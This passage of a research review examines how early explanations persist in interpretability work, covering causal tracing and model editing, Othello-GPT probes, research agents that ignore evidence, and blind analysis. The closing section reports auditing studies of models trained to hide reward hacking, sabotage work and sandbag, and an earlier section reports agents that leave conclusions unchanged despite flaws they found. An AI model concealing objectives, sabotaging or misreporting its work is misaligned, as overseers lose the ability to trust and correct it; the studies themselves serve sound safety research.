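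Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT work well in this model. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The team then tried to predict editing success across nine layers:

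| Information used for the prediction | Variation in editing success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME succeeded so often that there were few failures for tracing to predict. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% may mostly reflect its lower score there. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on reworded prompts or on whether they left facts about similar subjects unchanged, and when they used another dataset, GPT-2 XL, or a different method of locating facts.

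They also tested whether tracing could guide other kinds of editing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gives when noise is added to the subject, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. It helped most with the last task, which closely resembles tracing itself. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

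Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing that MLPs matter at the last token of the subject, which is also where ROME works best on average. Their explanation is that tracing shows where a model carries a fact while answering, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where a change can override that fact, and an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, knowing which layer stores it would be of little help in choosing where to edit.

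### How people who edit models responded

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), Bau's own group studied a language model with a different architecture and cited Hase and colleagues as a reason to test edits directly. They tried ROME at every layer on 2,000 facts. One part of their tracing evidence suggested editing a particular set of weights, but edits to another set worked better. They also swapped the subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, instead of adding noise, which can put a model in states it would never normally reach.

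Other papers continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) picked the fifth layer this way. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model and edited the first layer, where the effects were larger. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of a rule had their largest tracing effects in layers 2 to 4, while examples of the rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15. It divided its edits accordingly. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 prompts in each of six models and edited the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. It justified editing these layers on the grounds that tracing identifies the layers most critical for recalling facts, which is the inference Hase and colleagues had tested.

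Yet the criticism is fairly well known. *COMPKE* (2025), which introduces a test for edited models, mentions that tracing does not always find the best place to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) still calls choosing layers by tracing a common strategy, but it summarises the evidence against it and proposes using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to small changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a different problem, that tracing picked layers 12, 16 and 20 for three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. These are only examples, but anyone who wants to edit a single layer per fact would have to decide which wording to trust.

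Some recent results look more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, the correlation was 0.33, because editing kept working well in later layers where tracing effects had declined. The study therefore chose which layers to edit by measuring editing success directly. The 0.98 correlation is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings, since it compares layers, as the original ROME experiment did, and not individual facts within a layer.

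*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers selected by tracing with editing the last three layers, in a model that handles images and text. On one measure of how well edits generalised, the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9, while most other differences were under one point. But late layers are a weak baseline, given that ROME had trouble with the last layer of GPT-J. A fixed block of early-to-middle layers would have been a harder test of whether tracing adds anything.

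These papers show that three years after the correction, some researchers still used the old reasoning while others criticized it, but the papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

### A board that linear probes could not find

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out each disc's colour requires tracking every change.

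Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version was trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still just 0.02%, so the model could not have been relying on memorised games.

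The team trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, to test whether the model kept track of the board. A linear probe computes a learned weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the largest, so it can find only information that lies along a direction in the activations. A nonlinear probe, here a small network with one hidden layer, can first combine the activations in more complicated ways.

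The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% error on a network with random weights. The nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. On the random network their error was still about 25%, so the improvement evidently depended on something training had added to the network, not just on a powerful probe computing the board itself.

Li and colleagues then showed that the model used this information. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

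The team concluded that the model represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The experiments supported the first claim well, but the second depended on the probes' three categories being the right ones. The results would have been the same if the model had represented something else linearly and the nonlinear probe had translated it into black and white.

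### Mine and yours

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. Suppose that, for some square, its activations have the value +1 along one direction when the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

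Each colour corresponds to +1 on one turn and −1 on the next, so the value alone gives no information about colour. A linear probe can't recover the colour even if it is also given whose turn it is, because colour depends on the product of the two values and a linear probe can only add them. A nonlinear probe can learn the product. If the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, a linear probe works.

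In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with these categories on the first team's model. The table gives each paper's lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Categories | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
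| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the older method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11. They also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, alternating from turn to turn, which suggests that the model itself works in terms of "mine" and "yours".

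Nanda and colleagues presented the finding as an addition to the first paper, not a contradiction of it. That is fair to the paper's main claim, since better evidence now showed that the model represents the board. The original measurement was also correct, because linear probes do fail when they look for black and white. But the inference that no simple linear representation existed was wrong. They concluded that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" when they decide what a probe should look for. People looking at a board naturally sort the discs into black and white, but a model that plays both sides can use the same rules on every turn if it represents them as "mine" and "yours".

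The correction came out in September 2023, but Nanda had described it in a blog post that March, five months after the first paper. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the first paper, had reportedly thought that the representation was truly nonlinear, while Chris Olah of Anthropic predicted that the probe was computing colours from something linear. Wattenberg then co-wrote the correction, which showed that Olah was right and is a rare record of someone giving up an early explanation.

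### What later work on Othello-GPT changed

By October 2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* had built on Nanda's blog post and found that the linear representation generally got stronger in deeper layers. The representation also influenced the model's choice of move, mainly from about halfway through the network onward. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also worked on models trained on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules.

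*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probes with a baseline, which was how much of the board a probe could get right without following any changes of colour. The probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its 74.5% accuracy was no evidence that the model tracked those changes. The probe for mine and theirs was right 98.6% of the time and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

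Other work limited the claim that the model relies on its board. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Editing the board still changed the model's moves late in the game, so it may use the board alongside simpler shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who all worked on the first paper, accept this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, citing the 2023 paper for evidence that the model also uses "brittle heuristics".

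Later papers rarely report the nonlinear finding without its correction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear board as established, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes both findings before testing seven kinds of language model on the game. The general survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes both, and warns that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board. Citations of induction heads, by contrast, often omitted the original hedges.

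### Why one correction travelled further

The four questions from the start separate the two cases mainly at the last step.

| Question | Facts | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| What was the early evidence? | Tracing over 1,000 facts, and successful edits, compared only as averages | Accurate nonlinear probes, poor linear ones, and successful edits, all using black and white |
| How firm was the conclusion? | Firm about the middle layers, with a conjecture that they are interchangeable | Firm that the model represents the board, a little less so that the representation is nonlinear |
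| Could the later evidence decide? | Yes on whether tracing finds the best layer to edit, less so on where the model stores facts | Yes |
| Who changed their view, and how fast? | Bau's group within 15 months, some other editors not by 2026 | Wattenberg within a year, and later users of the model almost without exception |

The original authors' attitudes explain little of this difference, since neither team seems to have fought the new evidence. Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau, who was an author of both 2022 papers, for discussing their methods and conclusions. The first Othello team had released the model that Nanda used to correct its work. Wattenberg, a member of that team, went further and co-authored the correction, which may have helped to settle the matter.

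The form of the new evidence probably mattered more. Nanda and colleagues offered a simpler and more accurate replacement for the original, and anyone with the model could check it by changing the labels on a probe. Hase and colleagues showed that a step in a popular procedure was unnecessary. They suggested always editing an early-to-middle layer, but someone with an unfamiliar model still has to decide which layers those are. They can find out by testing edits at every layer, though this takes more work than tracing a hundred prompts.

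Researchers had also built editing tools on the first claim. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, ROME and the methods derived from it build on the finding that early and middle MLPs recall facts. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024), which used ROME to study the side effects of deleting facts, describes tracing as a crucial step in locating facts. Someone who uses such a tool can adopt its way of choosing layers without weighing the evidence for it. Nobody had built much on the other claim, that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

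The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A researcher who still used linear probes for black and white would get a quarter of the squares wrong and notice at once. An editor who uses tracing to choose a layer will usually get one that works, because ROME works at most layers, and the success will look like confirmation that tracing found the right one. The early idea can then survive without anyone discounting evidence against it.

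This makes anchoring hard to establish even among editors who still rely on tracing. They may not know of the criticism, or they may think average tracing results are good enough to find a suitable region of the network, which the criticism doesn't rule out. Anchoring would be a better explanation if they had compared traced layers with a fixed early-to-middle block, found no benefit from tracing, and kept using it.

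## AI agents that form and test hypotheses

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, with the same evidence in a different order or with the early evidence left out, whereas a human can't be made to forget an early result and repeat the investigation without it. Agents also now do parts of interpretability research, including proposing and testing roles for the parts of a circuit, so their own mistakes matter too.

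### Results that agents obtain and then ignore

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed over 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating molecules, mainly required carrying out a known procedure, while others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, required forming and testing hypotheses. A language model labelled each step in an agent's record as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of the records, and it revised one because a test had refuted it in only 26%.

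These figures probably overstate how much agents resist evidence. A long record may contain one ignored result among many that the agent used, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The 26% is also a share of all records, including those in which no test contradicted the agent. The rate of ignored results was lower on tasks that required hypotheses (60%) than on procedural tasks (82%), though 60% is still high when the results are supposed to decide the answer. The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some solved more tasks than others, but their reasoning had much the same structure.

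*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight systems each carried out 100 research tasks based on published papers, from first idea to final report. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In 60.8%, it acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion.

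One agent compared a neural network with a simple method for predicting a building's heating and cooling load, and found that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", yet it opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. This is bad reporting, but it isn't clearly anchoring, because the agent judged the evidence correctly and then didn't act on that judgement.

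A run by Qwen3.7-Max comes closer. The agent had read about a way to diagnose battery ageing by fitting voltage curves, but chose instead to model how the causes of ageing varied with operating conditions. It predicted that the main cause would change. When one cause dominated throughout, the agent looked for transitions within that cause instead of reconsidering its approach. Fei and colleagues' totals imply that at most about a quarter of runs got stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses like this. Fei and colleagues used an AI judge to produce these counts, and they have less confidence in the categories that depend on how an agent reasoned, which include tunnel vision and unfixed flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest recorded failures, at 14 per run, and Qwen3.7-Max had the most, at 18.

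Another way to test whether agents use evidence is to change it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers edited biological data so that it supported a different answer. Only 61% of runs followed the new evidence, and 30% gave the original answer. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of genes, changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. The agents that gave the original answer may have known it from training. They had not seen the original data earlier in the task, since each version of the data had its own run.

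### Sticking with a first hypothesis

Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, gave seven models a task similar to the artificial worlds psychologists built for students. An agent had to discover a hidden equation by choosing values for three to five variables and observing the result. Without guidance, no model solved more than 24.1% of the equations. The models tended to settle on a hypothesis early and then adjust it to fit new data. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share of repeated hypotheses reached 44%.

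Knežević and colleagues removed the step in which agents state an early hypothesis and found no consistent difference in performance. GPT-4o usually did better without the step, while Qwen2.5-32B did better with it. The agents could still form hypotheses in their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't fully test whether early hypotheses do harm, but it gives no sign that committing to a guess was the main problem.

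The agents also designed poor experiments. Without examples to follow, they changed exactly one variable in only 22% of their experiments. Guidance that included an instruction to change one variable at a time raised this share to 92%, and Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.7%. The guided version also told agents whether their hypotheses were right, but that feedback alone raised the success rate only to 13.2%. All seven models have since been overtaken, so the low success rates are weak evidence about current models.

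*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts Wason's number puzzle, replacing the numbers with words because models have probably seen the original. An agent might start with a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and have to discover that the rule is "animals" by proposing other sets of three. Its first guess is usually too narrow, such as "vertebrates". As in the original puzzle, it can discover the mistake only by proposing a set that doesn't fit the guess, such as three insects.

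GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of 100 games, the most of the 12 models, and only 27% of the sets it tested fitted its current guess. Models without extended reasoning solved at most 41%, and 66% to 82% of the sets they tested fitted their guess. The smallest models did poorly even with extended reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano solving only 12%. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games to favour testing sets that don't fit the guess, so the results don't show that agents should generally try to disprove their hypotheses.

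GPT-5.2-Chat, the best model, may have lost many games because it considered the wrong kind of hypothesis, not because it failed to drop one. In 92% of the games it lost, it at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, instead of their meaning. However, lost games last longer, which gives more time for odd guesses.

When an agent's early hypotheses end up supported, it is hard to tell whether the agent guessed well or was too stubborn to drop them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that had to state a probability for each hypothesis and cite evidence for every change in that probability. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported, which is consistent with either explanation.

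### Changing the order of the evidence

Several teams have varied the order in which language models receive evidence, but none of them used evidence from interpretability research.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 results from published biology studies, one at a time, and asked after each for the probability that a hypothesis was true. Some models gave earlier results slightly more weight. Among the models the team had trained itself, the largest bias was enough to turn odds of 3:1 into about 3.8:1. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the bias by about half that amount.

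A larger error in the opposite direction was that every model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its probabilities too much in response to new results. The worst, a version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning first, changed its log odds about eight times as much as the evidence justified. By contrast, the psychologists who read repeat studies had changed their minds too little. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) also found that reordering the same observations changed a language model's final predictions, but not those of a standard statistical method. When the researchers inserted one contradictory observation, the model recovered least if that observation came late, when few others remained to correct it.

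In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of 1,050 medical cases one at a time. After each fact, the model could wait or give a final diagnosis. Reordering the facts revealed before the evidence became sufficient changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model.

The order of the facts seems to have affected when the models committed to a diagnosis more than what they believed, so the disagreement may not reflect strong anchoring. When a model reached the point of sufficient evidence in both orders, it gave the possible diagnoses nearly the same probabilities. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases, and a model that answers after five facts will have seen different facts if the order changes. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since in a separate test models often responded differently to two kinds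 of added text that contained no new medical information. Extended reasoning made models answer too early more often. With it switched on, seven of the models did so in at least 94% of cases.

Feng and colleagues also inserted misleading facts early in each of 318 cases. Strongly misleading facts lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than weak ones, and the models still gave the wrong diagnosis extra probability after seeing the rest of the evidence. A perfect reasoner would also give a misleading fact some lasting weight, so these results don't show that seeing the fact early caused either effect.

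*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) most clearly separates looking for evidence from weighing it. The study changed the order of search results for agents that could choose what to read, and included a comparison in which the agents received all the evidence. The table shows the effect of order in percentage points for six of the nine models.

| Model | Agent decides what to read | Agent receives all the evidence |
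|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

For most models, the order mattered only because it affected what they read. They were more like the students who never plotted the gorilla than like someone who sees contrary evidence and explains it away. But the exact zeros in the last column suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal a small bias when models had all the evidence. Stronger models were not reliably better, since order affected GPT-5.6 Sol more than twice as much as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving agents a hypothesis at the start also had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol (42 points) but no harmful effect on Claude Opus 5.

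### Agents that explain circuits

Interpretability agents have to design tests as well as read results, and they are worse at designing tests. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested agents on 84 small networks that researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct function of each of the networks' 163 parts was known. The agent observed a part, proposed what it did, and ran an intervention to check. If the result refuted the hypothesis, the agent could propose another, up to three in total.

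| Model | Parts given the right type of role | Networks whose task it described correctly | Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

In a sample of 17 parts, the first three models' hypotheses nearly always followed from what the models had observed, scoring an average of 1.94 out of 2. The planned tests, which human raters scored, were often weaker. For example, in a network that detected spam keywords, one agent proposed that a part combined information from earlier words. It planned to disrupt the part and see whether performance fell. A fall would have shown that the part mattered, but not that it used earlier words.

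Even imperfect tests helped, since the share of tasks described correctly fell by between 1 and 14 percentage points when the researchers removed the testing stage. However, agents often skip testing when they can choose their own methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it worked out the task from examples without loading the network. It still described the tasks correctly as often as the agent that had to run tests, so a score based on final answers would not have shown the difference in method.

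An agent that did well on the small networks could still do poorly on a real one. On a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at describing the small networks' tasks, explained only one. It often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it.

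Real networks usually have no known program to check an agent's explanations against, so researchers compare the explanations with published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this for six circuit analyses, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system in which the same model read a fixed set of results once and could not run further experiments.

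Comparing an agent's explanations with published ones has two weaknesses. First, the published explanations may be incomplete. For example, the label "previous-token head" for one head in Pythia-160M proved too broad. The agent's experiments had not consistently found the published pattern in that head, so a strict grader would have penalised the agent for a reasonable doubt. Second, the model may have memorised the published answer. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the heads and their published roles, although it had never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis.

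To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its performance fell substantially only when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore using the evidence, because the shuffled results would not have hurt its performance if it had relied on memory alone. When fewer results were shuffled, it may have used memory to fill in what was missing, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern in the real results.

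The paper also proposes a test that needs no published answer. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap their weights and check whether the model's behaviour changes. On five tasks, the agent's groups of heads scored better than random groups on average, but worse than the human experts' groups. This test can show that heads do the same job, but not that the agent has described that job correctly.

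### An order test for interpretability agents

Nobody appears to have tested whether the order of evidence changes an interpretability agent's conclusions. The small networks with known programs would suit such a test, because an agent is unlikely to remember published explanations of their parts. Researchers could show some copies of an agent misleading attention patterns and then a decisive patching result, show others the same evidence in reverse order, and show the rest only the patching result. They would have to supply all the evidence themselves, or they would again be measuring what agents choose to read.

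The result would apply to agents, and only loosely to people. An agent can reread its whole record, whereas a person relies on memory and notes, and an agent has no reputation to protect. In the search experiments, most models were about as willing to abandon a dead end when the work was their own as when it was someone else's, but human researchers might be less willing to abandon their own. If agents did show an order effect, they might have learned it from human writing, or it might come from how language models process text.

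Agent experiments can still suggest what to test in people. As in the search study, an experiment on interpretability researchers could let one group choose which results to examine and show another group all of them. If early evidence misled only the group that chose, researchers would need help deciding which results to examine, and warnings about clinging to old explanations would do little good.

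## Blind analysis

Researchers who can see a result while still deciding how to calculate it may keep adjusting the method until the result looks right, which often means that it agrees with the explanation they already hold. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the researcher has made those decisions. It spread through particle physics from about 1990. According to Stanford News (2015), the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter later called in a *Nature* essay for its wider use. Interpretability researchers can make many such adjustments. To trace a circuit, they have to choose the prompts, the type of ablation and the score, and Mahale found that reasonable choices could place the same behaviour in either early or late layers.

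### How a small preference becomes a discovery

Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, calculate how little bias can produce a false signal. Suppose a detector records 2,500 background events in the region where a new particle would appear, and physicists apply ten filters that should each keep 90% of them. About 872 events should remain. If the physicists can see the result and set each filter to keep 1% more events than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is roughly three times the expected random variation, enough to look like a real signal. Klein and Roodman concede that biasing ten filters that much takes some effort or luck.

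Physicists can also bias a result much as Feynman described, by no longer looking for mistakes once the result is close to the accepted value. This may have happened with the speed of light. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940 were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. Klein and Roodman also checked about 80 later measurements of four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and found that the measurements tended to be closer to the average published at the time than to the modern value. This is only circumstantial evidence of bias, because experiments that share a technique can also share its faults. Blinding is therefore justified more by the bias it rules out than by any measured gain in accuracy.

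### Offsets, closed boxes and fake signals

In 1932 Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on the exact angle between the electron source and the detector, and Dunnington asked a machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not exactly 340. He measured the angle only after finishing everything else, so he could not work towards an expected answer.

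Physicists now usually get a computer to hide the answer. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about its size, so the team had numbers it might have been drawn towards. Its software displayed:

displayed value = *s* × true value + *C*

Here *s* is randomly +1 or −1, and *C* is a random number. KTeV aimed to measure the asymmetry to within 1 or 2 units of 0.0001, and drew *C* from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 units.

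Suppose the computer secretly picks *s* = −1 and *C* = 47, and the data give an actual result of 20. The screen shows −20 + 47 = 27. The team then corrects a detector fault, which raises the actual result to 22, and the screen changes to 25. The physicists can see that the correction shifted the result by 2, but not whether the result rose or fell, or whether it moved towards an earlier experiment's value. When they finish the analysis, they reveal *s* and *C* and recover 47 − 25 = 22. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to assess its errors fully, but it kept *C* secret until a week before announcing its first result.

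An offset does not suit a search for a rare event, where the result may depend on whether one or two events survive the filters. The E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which looked for a forbidden kaon decay, instead hid the region of the data where the decay would appear. The team set its filters using events outside this "box", then opened it and found nothing. The method works only if physicists know where the signal should be and can estimate the background there without looking. Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* describes how physicists used it in the search for the Higgs boson, after data up to the end of 2011 had hinted at a particle of a certain mass. They hid the region around that mass when they analysed new data, so that the early hint could not influence the analysis.

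The team at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada wanted its second measurement of neutrinos from the sun to be independent of its first. It was counting neutrons that the neutrinos had knocked loose, and to hide the true count it mixed in an unknown number of nearly identical neutrons produced by cosmic rays. This alone would have left a clue, because the true count couldn't be higher than the count the team saw, so the team also removed an unknown 20% to 40% of all events. It reversed both changes shortly before publication and got 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million the first time. Nobody could have steered the second figure towards the first, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would have been in an open analysis.

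Klein and Roodman recommend that a wider group review the analysis and approve the unblinding, rather than leaving the decision to the analysts. They also advise teams to decide in advance what to do if the box contains obvious background that they forgot to filter out. A team may still correct mistakes after unblinding, but it should state in its paper which changes it made afterwards.

### Hiding results in interpretability

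Interpretability researchers could use similar methods.

| Hidden from the analyst | Procedure | Similar method in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages activate a feature most | Mix them with other passages and ask the analyst to pick those that fit the proposed label | Fake signals |
| Which network is trained | Show the same displays for the trained network and a randomised copy, under code names | Fake signals |
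| Which ablation hit the proposed circuit | Also ablate decoy circuits of the same size, and code the results | Closed box |
| Where in the network an effect lies | Replace the names of layers and heads with random codes until the analyst has fixed the prompts, ablation and score | Hidden offset |

Each procedure needs someone other than the analyst to keep the key to the blinded data. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding to psychologists, with a data manager keeping the key and an analyst working on the blinded data. In interpretability, a short program could do most of the data manager's work.

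The annotators who looked for patterns in BERT's neurons followed a simple version of the first procedure, since they didn't know which sentences were random. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) is a precedent for the second. One team trained two nearly indistinguishable networks, one of them on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to say which was which. A randomised language model is much easier to spot because it writes nonsense, so the analyst should see only the passages that activate each network's features. If analysts can still tell the networks apart, the passages reflect something that training added.

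The third procedure depends on good decoys. *MechRL* (2026) compares a proposed circuit with a random one of the same size. Almost any sensible circuit will beat a random one, so this comparison can show that the choice of parts matters, but not that it is the best available. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes harder comparisons by replacing anything from a single component to 75% of a known circuit with other parts of the network.

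Geng and colleagues' results also show that blinding can't correct a bad score. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and checking how closely the output matches the intact model's. The team counted how often this score ranked one circuit above another that reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts. In a task about completing a range of years, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The test used to determine which circuit was worse also took its replacements from other prompts, which favours that method. Even so, an analyst using zeros could follow every rule of blinding and, by this test, choose the worse circuit about half the time.

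### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model without being told its hidden objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. These flaws included giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

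The audit's interpretability tools included a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents used to plant the objective, so it was more likely than an ordinary one to contain relevant features. The replication used an ordinary autoencoder on a similar model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies, the researchers found one that activated when the model exploited a flaw. But they already knew the objective. In the original model, before anyone planted the behaviour, the same feature activated mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. A blinded analyst could easily have labelled it "technical text" without examining it further. The researchers did not run a new game, and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

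In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a test in which Anthropic mixed three models it had trained to sabotage its work with two models it had not trained to do so. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does this job when Anthropic audits new models, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two.

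The innocent models also raised suspicions. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other clear examples of sabotage and did not conclude that it was a saboteur. Someone who knew they were auditing a saboteur might have treated that report as proof. The agent's own summary exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the clearest evidence against the other two. This was a single audit by one person, and none of the saboteurs had learned to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately underperform, shows that keeping auditors blind is difficult, since its rules required them to disclose any accidental exposure to the answer.

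Human auditors can't repeat the game once they learn the answer, so *AuditBench* uses AI agents instead. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and gave an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, different tools for finding them. It had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In some runs it also had summaries of earlier automated tests of the model, so the results provide a rare comparison of investigations with and without early leads.

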